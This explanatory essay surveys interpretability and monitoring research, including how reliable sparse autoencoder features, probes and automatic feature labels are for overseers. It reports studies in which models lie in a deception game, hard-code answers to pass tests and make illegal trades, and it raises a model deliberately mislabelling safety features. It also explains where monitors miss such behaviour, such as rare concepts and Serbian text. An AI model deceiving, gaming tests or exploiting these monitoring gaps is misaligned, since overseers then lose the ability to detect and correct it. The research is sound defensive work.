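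Disagreement between models doesn't show that a category is wrong. When two models sort a passage differently, one of them may be right, or the passage may support both readings. The researchers had no human analysis to compare with, so they could not establish whether Opus's workload categories were better than GPT-4.1's. A reviewer can still use disagreement to decide which passages to read first, but it won't help them find anything that all the models overlook.

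Checking validity requires outside evidence, such as human judgement or a later outcome. In *Principal Trait Analysis*, Ikram, McNichols and colleagues (2026) used both to check machine-generated categories. They had a language model derive traits of people who work with AI tutors and coding assistants, such as how much context a student gives when asking for help. A second model then scored each session on each trait from 1 to 5, using a setting that makes its answers as repeatable as possible.

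Two people with tutoring experience scored ten of the sessions on ten traits. They agreed with each other at .447 on weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They agreed less with the model, at .225 and .340, and the model's scores were on average more than half a point higher than either person's. So the model could give nearly the same scores every time and still not match a tutor's. The tutors also disagreed considerably with each other, so human judgement can be an unreliable standard for categories like these.

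The other check used exam results. In one semester, students' earlier marks explained 34% of the variation in exam scores, and adding the ten traits raised this to 48%. In the next semester, the improvement could have been due to chance. When the researchers applied the formula from one semester to the other semester's students, it did worse than earlier marks alone in three of four tests. Ten sessions is a small sample, and the traits describe users rather than AI systems, but overseers could run the same two checks on categories of model behaviour.

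### How common is emotional support?

The effect of definitions is easiest to see when two developers try to count the same thing. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each measured how often people bring personal matters to their chatbots. Both companies used language models to sort the material into categories written by researchers, so any differences in the results come from the researchers' choices as well as the models' sorting.

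Anthropic published its results in *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025). OpenAI's economists wrote their study with David Deming of Harvard. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* and the United Nations University each report some of that study's figures. A later Anthropic study, *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), used a different definition.

| Study | What it counted | Unit | Share |
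|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Counselling, coaching, interpersonal advice, companionship and romantic or sexual roleplay | Conversations | 2.9% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Companionship and roleplay only | Conversations | Under 0.5% |
| Anthropic, 2026 | People asking what they should do in their personal lives | Conversations | About 6% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Relationships and personal reflection | Messages | 1.9% |
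| OpenAI, 2025 | Games and role-play | Messages | 0.4% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | "Expressing", or neither asking for information nor wanting something produced | Messages | 11% |

Anthropic and OpenAI used different categories to measure how often people discuss personal matters with Claude (2.9%) and ChatGPT (1.9%). Anthropic's figure includes roleplay, which OpenAI counted separately at 0.4%. Adding that to OpenAI's figure removes two fifths of the gap. Anthropic's figure also includes coaching, on subjects from job-search strategies to the meaning of life. OpenAI gave each message exactly one of 24 topics, and its topics for teaching, practical advice, and health and self-care probably included messages that Anthropic would have called coaching or counselling.

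The two companies also count different units. Anthropic's 2.9% is the share of conversations it calls affective, while OpenAI's 1.9% is a share of messages. If affective conversations contained twice as many messages as other conversations, they would account for 5.6% of messages. If they contained half as many, they would account for 1.5%. Either change is larger than the gap between the two companies' figures. Readers can easily miss the distinction, and The Nightly's *ChatGPT's most searched* reported OpenAI's figure as a share of conversations.

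Anthropic's total also depended on its decisions to exclude requests for stories or other content and to ignore roleplay with fewer than four messages from the user. Anthropic's *Appendix to "How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship"* (2025) describes a test of what the categories left out. Claude judged which of 116,015 conversations mattered emotionally to the user, and 86% of the ones it selected fell into at least one of the study's categories. The rest often involved medical information, dream interpretation or poetry analysis, which Anthropic had deliberately excluded. Including them would have raised the total from 2.9% to at most about 3.4%.

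Sorting errors could matter as much as these choices. Human raters and Claude agreed on the type of conversation in 84.3% of a set of 100. Unlike alpha, that figure isn't corrected for chance, and it doesn't show how often Claude mistook an ordinary conversation for an affective one. If Claude made that mistake in one of every hundred ordinary conversations, about a third of the 2.9% classified as affective would be errors.

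Differences in definitions and units could therefore explain the whole gap between the companies, although their products and users surely differ too. Anthropic, for example, trains Claude to discourage romantic and sexual roleplay. To separate these causes, the companies would need something like the shared codebook in the interview study, and each would have to apply both sets of definitions to its own data.

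Similar figures can also be misleading. Anthropic's "under 0.5%" for companionship and roleplay is close to OpenAI's 0.4% for games and role-play, but the categories differ. Anthropic's definition of companionship covers anyone who turns to Claude for friendship, social support or relief from loneliness. OpenAI's scheme would probably put a lonely person confiding in ChatGPT under relationships and personal reflection, while someone playing a word game would count towards the 0.4%.

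*Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) shows that companionship spreads across topics when researchers define it by the role the user gives the chatbot. Where people treated ChatGPT as a companion, 43.3% of the use was roleplay and 24.3% concerned mental health. An overseer who looked only at those two topics would have missed nearly a third of the companionship use.

A single company's figures also depend on the question it asks. OpenAI's "expressing" category is almost six times the size of its category for relationships and personal reflection. The "expressing" category includes play and leaves out requests for relationship advice, which count as "asking", so it isn't an upper limit on emotional use. Anthropic's share roughly doubled between its two studies, but the later one included guidance on health, careers and money. Only 12% of the guidance concerned relationships, or about 0.7% of all conversations.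 The later study also kept only one conversation per user, so the two figures can't show whether emotional use grew.

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, ran 25 classifiers on conversations instead of sorting them by topic. Each classifier looked for one sign, such as loneliness, dependence on the chatbot, or the chatbot calling the user by a pet name. Someone who mentioned their loneliness while asking for help with a tax return could trigger one of these classifiers, but a list of topics would show only tax. Most of the classifiers detected their sign three to ten times as often in spoken conversations as in written ones.

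They also found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the signs, which a percentage of all messages can't show. OpenAI's researchers called the 1.9% "fairly small", according to The Nightly, but it amounts to about 47 million messages a day at ChatGPT's mid-2025 volume. Those messages could come from millions of people who each ask one question about a partner, or from far fewer who talk to the chatbot for hours. An overseer worried about dependence would need to count by user to tell which.

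## Does a dictionary of internal features contain the classes an overseer needs?

Unlike clusters and codebooks, features could reveal things that never appear in a transcript, such as a model recognising that a request is harmful and helping anyway. An auditor can search a dictionary for such a feature, but will find it only if training the dictionary produced one. That depends on how common the concept is and on the random starting point of the training, not on how much the concept matters to an overseer.

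### How training fills the dictionary

A language model produces an activation, x, for each token, which is a word or part of a word. Leaving aside a constant, the autoencoder breaks x down like this:

x = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + e

Each d is the direction of one dictionary entry, a list of numbers as long as x that stays fixed after training. Each z is the strength of that entry for this token, usually zero. The error, e, is whatever the entries fail to reproduce. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard formula. Training makes the average of this quantity as small as possible:

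L = ‖e‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, the second penalises heavy use of the entries, and λ sets the balance between them. Without the second term, the autoencoder could mix hundreds of entries to reconstruct each activation, and no single entry would need to mean anything. A popular variant called TopK replaces the penalty with a fixed limit on how many entries can be active at once.

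Suppose a concept appears with strength a in a share p of activations, in a direction that no entry covers. Each appearance adds a² to the loss. If the concept had its own entry, the best strength for that entry would be the z that minimises (a − z)² + λz, which is a − λ/2. The loss per appearance would then be λa − λ²/4, so the entry would save

a² − (λa − λ²/4) = (a − λ/2)²

each time, or p(a − λ/2)² on average. In an invented case, λ is 0.4 and the dictionary has room for one more entry. It could go to a strong but rare concept, that the employer named in a letter doesn't exist, or to a weak but common one, a line break inside a list.

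| Candidate | Strength (a) | Appearances per million activations | Saving each time | Saving per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented employer | 2.2 | 10 | 4 | 40 |
| Line break in a list | 0.7 | 1,000 | 0.25 | 250 |

The entry goes to the line break because, as in k-means, how often something appears matters more than how distinctive it is. If the squared length of an activation averages 100, an entry for invented employers would improve the reconstruction by only four parts in ten million. The concept would have to appear 63 times per million to get the entry instead.

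The entry for a broad concept can also absorb a narrower concept that has no entry of its own. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026), a theoretical paper, considers a model in which "labrador" is active only when "dog" is. If the dictionary has an entry for "dog" but none for "labrador", the best "dog" entry has to absorb the labrador direction, however different the two directions are. Similarly, an entry for employment references could absorb the invented ones.

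Korznikov and colleagues measured how many features autoencoders miss. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, about 20 at a time, and gave each autoencoder exactly 3,200 entries. Some features were far more common than others, as in real models. All four designs they tested explained about 71% of the variance in the activations, which would normally count as a good result, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the best, TopK, recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. Rarity wasn't the only obstacle, because when every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them but the other three still recovered almost none.

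### Same text, different dictionary

A dictionary's training starts from random values set by a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared dictionaries that differed only in their seeds. They counted a feature as shared if the other dictionary had a counterpart pointing in a similar direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction). For Llama 3 8B, a model from Meta, two dictionaries of 131,000 features shared only 30% of them. Smaller dictionaries for a smaller model shared 42%. When they trained nine of these smaller dictionaries, about 35% of the features in any one had no counterpart in the other eight.

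Many of the unshared entries were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a short description predicted its activity well, but the second dictionary had nothing like it. The entries that were active least often were also the least likely to recur in another dictionary, which is a problem for anyone looking for rare behaviour. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up the model's activity, but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

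In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more reassuring results. They trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 entries each on GPT-2, a small, early OpenAI model, and found that a feature had a match in about 75% of the other dictionaries on average. About half the features were stable, with a match in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and about a tenth were unstable, with a match in at most 5%. The overlap is much higher than for Llama, but the dictionaries were also much smaller, and Paulo and Belrose had found that overlap falls as dictionaries grow.

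The stable features carried most of the useful signal. Switching off unstable features barely affected the reconstruction or GPT-2's next-token predictions, even when the researchers switched off four times as many unstable features as stable ones. Unstable features tended to respond to surface details, such as punctuation and word fragments. Their share fell at first with more training, then levelled off at about 8%.

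Together, the unstable features occupied much the same region of the activation space in every run. A feature may therefore fail to reappear because another run divided that region differently. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect in a simulation, but they don't claim that it explains every unstable feature.

Paulo and Belrose's results give an auditor who has searched one dictionary and found nothing a reason to try other seeds. If a feature appears in 30% of runs, five dictionaries have an 83% chance of including it. If it appears in 5% of runs, the auditor would need 14 dictionaries for an even chance. Gerasimov and colleagues' results, however, suggest that the auditor has probably not missed much of what shapes the model's ordinary predictions, and that a concept without its own entry may still show up as a combination of several entries.

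That reassurance is based on averages over ordinary text. A feature that is active on one token in a million hardly affects an average, whatever it does on that token. GPT-2 is also too weak to show most of the behaviour overseers worry about. Gerasimov and colleagues then built dictionaries from the features that recurred most often across runs, and these dictionaries reconstructed activations about as well as ordinary ones. An auditor would get more consistent results from them, but they would probably lack some rare features.

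### The part with no category

A codebook's residual category contains whole cases, which someone can open and read. The error term is harder to inspect because every activation has one. It is the part of each activation that no feature in the dictionary describes, so it has no label and appears in no list of features.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied this leftover material in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. They tried to predict the error from the activation by linear regression, which would fail if the error were random noise. The regression predicted about half of the error vector and over 90% of its norm, or length. These figures varied across models, layers and dictionaries, from 15% to 72% for the vector and from 70% to 95% for the norm.

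The researchers infer that dictionaries mostly fail to learn some large regions of the activation space. Some of the predictable error is probably features that a bigger dictionary would include. The unpredictable part stayed about the same size in the middle layers however large the dictionary was, and a new dictionary trained on it had slightly less interpretable entries. Both parts affected the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size, so an auditor can't dismiss either as harmless.

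Larger dictionaries also did poorly mostly on the same tokens as smaller ones. A bigger dictionary will have smaller errors, but they will still be concentrated in the same places. If a smaller dictionary describes conversations about fraud badly, a larger one trained the same way will probably also describe them worse than other conversations.

An overseer can't tell from the size of the error how many concepts the dictionary is missing. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, the error can include both real structure that suits no dictionary of this kind and mistakes in fitting the dictionary. An overseer would learn more by asking how much of one particular signal the error contains.

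Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, answered this question for one form of cheating, in which a model writes code that passes the visible tests by hard-coding the expected answers. They used a published linear probe, a detector that multiplies each number in an activation by a weight learned from labelled examples and adds up the results. The dictionary's reconstruction of the activations kept 26% of the probe's signal, and the other 74% was in the reconstruction error. Removing the 50 features that contributed most to the probe's score changed its verdict on the original activations in only 2% of cases. The result covers one probe and one dictionary, but an auditor who relied on that dictionary's features would have had about a quarter of the available evidence of cheating.

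One remedy, which *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* describes as part of an audit, is to train a second dictionary on whatever the first fails to reconstruct. The new entries have no names at first, so each needs an explanation and a test. However, the second dictionary also leaves some error, and its training still puts rare patterns at a disadvantage.

### The choice of training text

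Another remedy is to train the dictionary on narrower text. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained dictionaries on about 195,000 medical questions and answers and compared them with Google's general-purpose dictionaries for the same models. The medical dictionaries explained 15–20% more of the variance. Linear regression could also predict less of their error, which suggests that the medical dictionaries had missed fewer learnable features. Their entries included infectious mononucleosis and injuries to the femur, while the general dictionary's entries for the same material included the word "often" and the articles "a" and "an".

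O'Neill and colleagues conclude that a medical dictionary of reasonable size can learn all the features its field requires. Their evidence of high explained variance doesn't establish this, because the autoencoders in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial test also explained most of the variance but missed most of the features.

The text used to train a dictionary can determine whether a single entry captures a concept that matters for safety. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, trained two dictionaries of 32,768 entries on the same small chat model, one with general web text and the other with chatbot conversations. They then tried to reproduce the model's "refusal direction", the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless instructions, using entries from each dictionary. It took more than 32 entries from the web-text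 dictionary to do this better than one entry from the chat dictionary.

The chat dictionary's best entry was active at the end of harmful requests, just before the model refused. The closest entry in the web-text dictionary often responded to words such as "bomb" and "terrorists". With the web-text dictionary, an auditor could track mentions of danger but could not cleanly track refusal, even though both dictionaries came from the same model. The usual quality score showed little of this difference, since the two dictionaries explained 81% and 75% of the variance on chat text.

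Kissane and colleagues suggest the same reason as in the invented line-break case. Harmful instructions are rare in web text, whereas writing about harm is common, so an entry for refusal would take up limited space for little benefit. They trained only one dictionary on each kind of text, so part of the difference could be due to the random seed. But the text seemed to matter more than the version of the model. A dictionary trained with chat text on the original model, before its developers turned it into a chatbot, reproduced the refusal direction better than the web-text dictionary did.

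An overseer worried about fraud could train a dictionary on text that contains a lot of it. But choosing the text this way decides part of the taxonomy in advance, and a behaviour nobody thought to include would probably have no entry.

### Features compared with simple probes

If overseers can already name a behaviour and collect examples of it, they can train a probe and don't need a dictionary entry. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) compared the two approaches on detecting harmful intent in requests to Google's Gemma 2 9B model. The hardest test used new datasets and new jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to get around a model's safeguards. It also included harmless requests about harmful text, such as a request to list synonyms for its key words.

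The probe scored 0.999 on AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. No single feature could separate even the training examples well. A combination of about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse on the new requests. Training the dictionary further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The researchers also trained a probe on the dictionary's reconstructions, which leave out the error. Its AUROC was less than 0.002 below the original probe's on familiar kinds of request, but 0.048 below on new kinds. So the error contained information about harmful intent that was most useful on unfamiliar kinds of request. Smith and colleagues could not establish why no feature matched harmful intent. The dictionary may have missed the concept or learned it badly, or the model may have no single concept of harmful intent.

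Probes also did better than features in studies of other behaviours, though not always by much. In *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026), a probe on the original activations detected sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) with 100% accuracy, compared with 93–100% for a probe on features. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) examined whether models recognise that a question can be answered. Probes beat features on the kinds of question they had been trained on, and the features transferred inconsistently to new kinds.

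A score of 0.999 does not guarantee good results on other datasets. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes for harmful requests flagged 29–42% of the harmless but harmful-sounding prompts in one dataset. The best threshold for raising an alarm also differed between datasets, so overseers need to set it using their own data.

Features can sometimes reveal something that nobody has thought of, which a probe can't do. While preparing their data, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected the data before training the final probes, which might otherwise have relied on the same shortcut without anyone noticing.

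### What a failed search shows

The probe detected harmful intent from activations where no single feature was enough, so the model had the information even though the dictionary had no matching feature. Dictionaries can also lack features for ordinary knowledge. Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, but O'Neill and colleagues recount that Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary.

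Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a certain concept. If a dictionary includes 60% of the concepts that the model has, and the search finds nothing, the probability falls to 29%:

(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5) ≈ 0.29

If the dictionary includes only 8% of them, roughly the result for three of the four designs in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial test, the same search lowers the probability only to 48%. The 8% figure may be the better guide for a rare concept, in which case the auditor has learned almost nothing. The calculation also assumes that the auditor would recognise the right entry, but they could miss it if its label is misleading.

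A successful probe is much better evidence that the information is there, but it doesn't show that the model uses it. Tiwari and colleagues studied a probe for truth in a Gemma model that was answering "true" or "false" under instructions to deceive. Removing 16 random features changed about 1% of the answers. Removing the 16 most closely aligned with the probe changed about 6%, and removing 16 that were aligned and also had a strong estimated influence on the answer changed about 12%. Much of what the probe detected therefore had little effect on what the model said. To find out whether a model acts on a concept, an auditor has to alter the activations and see whether the answers change.

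## Does a feature's automatic label say what the feature does?

A feature is only a direction in activation space, so an auditor looking for "deception" in a dictionary of features has to search the labels. A wrong label can cause the search to miss the right feature or return one that responds to something else. Researchers have found both kinds of error, as well as labels that are accurate in English but predict the feature's activity poorly in another language.

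### How a language model writes and scores a label

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the method in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) and applied it to neurons, the individual units of a model. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* describes its three steps. First, GPT-4 reads texts on which a neuron was active, with the strength of the activity marked, and writes a short explanation. Next, GPT-4 uses the explanation to simulate how active the neuron would be on each token of a text. Finally, a program compares the simulated activity with the real one.

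The comparison can be a correlation, as in Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*:

r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(p − p̄)²)

Here a is the real activity on a token, p is the predicted activity, and ā and p̄ are their averages over the text. The best possible score is 1, and 0 means that the label is no help. Take the invented feature "agreeing with the user", which really responds to any polite phrase, and the sentence "I agree, thank you very much":

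| | I | agree | thank | you | very | much | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activity | 0 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 2 | |
| Predicted from "agreeing with the user" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.63 |
| Predicted from "polite phrases" | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0.95 |

The better label scores higher only because the sentence includes thanks. On the words "I agree" alone, both labels would score 1, so a score depends on which texts the researchers test.

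OpenAI released GPT-4's explanations of every neuron in GPT-2, along with scores for them. In a summary reposted by AI Singapore (2024), the company acknowledged that the vast majority scored poorly and that they were worse than explanations written by people. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the explanations that GPT-4 had scored highest. Even these had high error rates when read as claims that a neuron responds to a concept and to nothing else. They did even worse as claims about cause, because changing the neurons had little or no effect on how the model handled the concept. A label written from a feature's inputs may therefore reveal little about how the feature affects the model's output.

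Current pipelines keep the basic procedure but apply it to dictionary features, sometimes millions of them. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) describes a simpler test that many of these pipelines also use, called detection scoring. A judge model reads the label and a text and decides whether the feature is active on that text. The score reflects how often the judge is right. Many researchers get their labels from Neuronpedia, a public directory of features whose default labeller is a small, cheap Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

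### What the strongest examples leave out

A labelling model usually reads only the texts on which a feature is most active. Suppose a feature is active on 10,000 passages. It is strongly active on 500 in which someone agrees with the user, and more weakly active on the other 9,500, in which someone is merely polite. The 20 strongest examples will all show agreement, so the label "agreeing with the user" will fit everything the labelling model read but only 5% of the passages on which the feature is active. Testing the label on a random sample of all the active passages would reveal this mistake, but testing it on more of the strongest ones would not.

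Labels can also be too broad if the test contains few near misses. In *Automated Feature Labeling with Token-Space Gradient Descent*, Schulz and Fallows (2025) built an artificial feature that was active only on mammals. They adjusted a label mathematically until a model could use it to predict the feature's activity, rather than asking a model to suggest one. On ordinary text, where other animals were rare, the method produced "animal". After the researchers added many more mentions of birds, frogs and other non-mammals, it produced "mamm", the first part of "mammal".

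Suppose a feature responds only to mammals but is labelled "animal". If a test has 50 mammals, 49 words that aren't animals and one bird, the label is right 99 times out of 100. If 25 of the 100 words are birds, it is right only 75 times. An overseer could face the same problem with a feature for invented employers. If the test texts include few real employers, the label "employers" would score nearly as well as the correct one.

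The judge must also be able to recognise the concept. Schulz and Fallows could not get the label "palindrome" for a feature active on palindromes, because their judge could not reliably identify palindromes even when they gave it the right label. A correct label for a subtle kind of misconduct could score badly for the same reason.

### How many labels are wrong?

In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) read the strongest examples for 200 randomly chosen features in one Neuronpedia dictionary for Google's Gemma 3 27B model. They found no coherent pattern for 155 of the features. Of the labels for the other 45, 23 were accurate and 22 were wrong. So only 11.5% of the 200 features had both a recognisable pattern and a label that described it.

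Not all of the 155 cases are labelling mistakes. Some features may have no simple meaning, and others may follow a pattern that the researchers did not spot. But the basic procedure requires a description either way, and an overseer can't tell from the label that the feature's examples had nothing obvious in common.

Li and colleagues came across bad labels while training language models to describe the features of Llama 3.1 8B. A judge model compared the new descriptions with Neuronpedia's labels, and the researchers inspected 100 descriptions that had scored zero. In 43.5% of these cases, the original label was ambiguous or wrong. The judge had made a mistake in 11%, and in 18% the feature was active too rarely to characterise well. Only about 27% were errors by the trained model.

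One feature responded to phrases such as "rather than". Its original label was about technical terms for computational processes, but the trained model correctly described it as responding to comparisons and contrasts. The 43.5% figure shows that a test can penalise a good description when existing labels are used as the correct answers. It doesn't estimate how many labels are bad overall, because Li and colleagues inspected only cases where the two descriptions disagreed completely. On the correlation score, Neuronpedia's labels averaged 0.43, slightly below the trained model's 0.45.

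### The same meaning in another language

A label can fit its examples and still fail on other text with the same meaning. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested this with English, Russian and Serbian. Serbian is useful because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a program can convert one into the other without changing the words.

The test used 300 sentences from news, children's non-fiction and travel writing, which professionals had translated into Russian and Serbian. Claude Opus 4.6 reworded each English sentence and translated the new version. Native speakers checked the results and corrected any errors. Karne then recorded which features of Gemma 3 27B were active at the end of each sentence, using dictionaries of 16,384 features.

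The test included only features that were active on both the original English sentence and the reworded Russian one. These differ in language, alphabet and wording, so a feature active on both probably responds to meaning. The feature's label also had to describe content, such as "diseases and conditions", rather than something like "Cyrillic characters". Karne counted a miss whenever the feature was inactive on another version of the same sentence. The table shows the share of misses at four depths in the 62-layer model.

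| Layer | English, reworded | Russian, original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, features missed the Serbian sentences about four times as often as the reworded English ones (30.1% on average against 7.3%). They missed Serbian sentences in Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as the same sentences in Latin script. At layer 16, features missed Serbian only about 1.4 times as often as reworded English, and they missed the two scripts about equally often. The gap between Serbian and English was wider in Gemma 3 1B, a much smaller model, where features in the deepest layer tested missed 53.8% of the Serbian sentences and 5.9% of the reworded English ones.

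One feature labelled "Olympic athletes" was active on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic Serbian. Nothing in the label indicated this. Labels from Claude Sonnet and from Gemini gave nearly the same results, so a better labelling model alone would probably not have fixed the problem.

Karne suggests that features work best on the kinds of text the model saw most in training. English makes up 40–45% of pages in a large web archive, Russian 6–7% and Serbian less than 0.3%. Serbian websites use Latin script more than Cyrillic. Miss rates are higher for the rarer kinds of text, which makes the explanation plausible, but the study did not test it by varying the training text.

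The fourfold figure probably overstates the difference between languages. Karne chose features already active on the English original, which gave the reworded English an advantage, and therefore treats the gap as an upper limit. This doesn't affect the comparison between the two Serbian alphabets, because neither was used to select features. Recording only the end of each sentence may also have inflated the number of misses, because a feature could have been active earlier. A monitor that checks every token might miss fewer features.

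In a hand check of 60 misses, the labels described their features' strongest examples at least partly in 92% of cases, but the labelled concept was present in the missed sentence in only 58%. One feature labelled "emergency preparedness" had been active on a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands. In cases like this, the feature was responding to something broader than its label, so its inactivity in Serbian doesn't mean that it missed an emergency.

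Meng and colleagues found accurate labels for only 11.5% of features in the same model, compared with Karne's 92%. The gap may reflect which features were tested. Meng and colleagues sampled at random, while Karne's features had already passed two tests for meaning and came from dictionaries one-sixteenth the size. An overseer who picks features at random from a large dictionary should expect results closer to those of Meng and colleagues.

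### Watching a feature labelled "deception"

Suppose an overseer monitors a chatbot with a feature labelled "deception", and the chatbot sends 1,000 deceptive messages in English and 1,000 in Cyrillic Serbian. If the feature missed deceptive messages at the layer-53 rates, it would flag 927 of the English messages and 654 of the Serbian ones. The overseer would see about 29% fewer flags in Serbian and might conclude that the chatbot was more honest with Serbian users.

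This application is an inference, because Karne uses a "deception" label as an example but did not test such a feature. The study used ordinary factual sentences, and a real deception feature could transfer better or worse than average.

DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested such labels more directly in *The Secret Agenda*, though only in English and on a small scale. They adapted a party game in which one player secretly leads the opposing side. The model played that role, the other players demanded to know its allegiance, and telling the truth would probably lose it the game. All 38 models they tested lied at least once.

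The researchers looked at Gemma features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation". Most of these features were inactive during most of the model's lies. Only "secrecy in interactions" was reliably active. They also tried to stop Llama 3.3 70B from lying by turning down features whose labels mentioned deception. They tested more than 100 such features, and the model kept lying. Turning down a feature for bananas, however, did stop the model from mentioning them.

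DeLeeuw and colleagues call their results preliminary, and some models played as few as two games. They suggest that the labels may be inaccurate or that lying may involve many features at once. The labels could instead be accurate but describe text about deception, such as a novel with a treacherous friend, while the model can lie without writing such text. The web-text dictionary in the refusal study had a similar limitation.

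In a second test, about insider trading, the researchers ignored the labels and looked at overall patterns of feature activity. These patterns separated cases where a model made the illegal trade from cases where it refused, which suggests that a dictionary can hold useful information that isn't in its labels. However, the features that differed most included ones for trading code and for quantity fields in structured data, so the patterns may partly reflect the format of a trade order.

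### One label, many features

Even an accurate label may not distinguish one feature from another. McCann examined 722 features from two small language models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. The features had only 235 different labels among them, and 82% shared a label with at least one other feature. For example, 101 features at 18 different places in the models had the label "plural nouns".

People wrote these labels after studying each feature in detail. Some also added notes, which show differences between features with the same label. For features labelled "plural nouns", one note mentions algebra, another scientific writing and another multiple languages. An overseer who saw only the labels would miss these distinctions.

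Information theory measures the loss in bits. One bit is enough to choose between two equally likely options, and each further bit doubles the number of options. Picking out one of 722 features takes log₂ 722, or about 9.5 bits, but a label chosen from a list of 235 can supply at most log₂ 235, or about 7.9 bits. Even if each label covered the same number of features, the reader would be about 1.6 bits short and would have to choose among roughly three features.

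In practice some labels cover far more features than others, which makes the shortfall larger. For a label shared by n features, log₂ n bits are still missing. Averaging over all the features gives

Σ (n/722) · log₂ n ≈ 2.85 bits

where the sum runs over the 235 labels. That is equivalent to choosing among about seven features. "Plural nouns" alone contributes (101/722) × log₂ 101, or about 0.93 bits, nearly a third of the total.

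The usual scores can't reveal this problem, because they test each feature separately. The label "plural nouns" could predict the activity of all 101 features well and score highly each time. McCann proposes a different test. Take two features that are often active on the same texts, find a text that activates only the first and another that activates only the second, and ask a judge which text fits the first feature's label better. If the label fits both equally, the judge can only guess and will be right half the time. A correction that takes less computation divides a label's score by the number of features that share it, so a score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" would fall to less than 0.01. This seems too harsh when several features do respond to the same thing.

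McCann expects automatic labels to collide at least as often, because language models also write short, general phrases, but has not measured this. The rate may be lower in a typical dictionary. The 722 features came from a research project, and many of the common labels concern singular and plural words, so the collection probably has more near-duplicates than a random sample would. A language model could also write longer labels if asked.

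An overseer risks choosing the wrong feature when several have the same label. If ten features are labelled "agreeing with the user", one might respond to agreement about facts, another to flattery and another to polite phrases in emails. A dashboard that tracked only the email feature could show no change while flattery doubled.

### Repairs, and what they remove

One remedy is to give a feature several descriptions. Karne mentions PRISM, a pipeline that does this for features with more than one meaning. The invented feature could then be listed under both "agreeing with the user" and "polite phrases", if the labelling model saw examples of both. More descriptions would also help tell similar features apart, but they would not reveal that a feature often fails in Serbian unless someone tested it in that language.

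Testing labels on new examples addresses that more directly. OpenAI raised its explanations' scores by having GPT-4 suggest possible counterexamples, measuring the neuron's activity on them and revising the explanation. For a feature labelled "agreeing with the user", GPT-4 might suggest a polite letter of complaint. The feature would be active on it, so the label would have to change. Karne suggests drawing examples from several languages, or flagging features that respond inconsistently to equivalent texts. The entry for the skier could then read "Olympic athletes, unreliable in Cyrillic Serbian". Nobody has yet shown how well these tests work across a whole dictionary of features.

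A model can also label a feature without seeing example texts. Meng and colleagues trained one to describe a feature from its direction alone, by adding that direction to the model's own activations. Its descriptions were sometimes more precise than existing labels. Neuronpedia labelled one feature "lasting, enduring, eternal states", but the word that activated it most was always "forever", which was the trained model's description. On a random sample of features with the most reliable labels, the best version of the model agreed with the existing label 56% of the time. But its training labels were made in the usual way, so it may have learned some of their mistakes.

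Schulz and Fallows raise a different concern, that a language model with harmful aims could deliberately write poor labels for the features that matter for safety. Their mathematical search doesn't ask a model to suggest labels, but it still uses one to judge them. So far, the search can produce only single-token labels.

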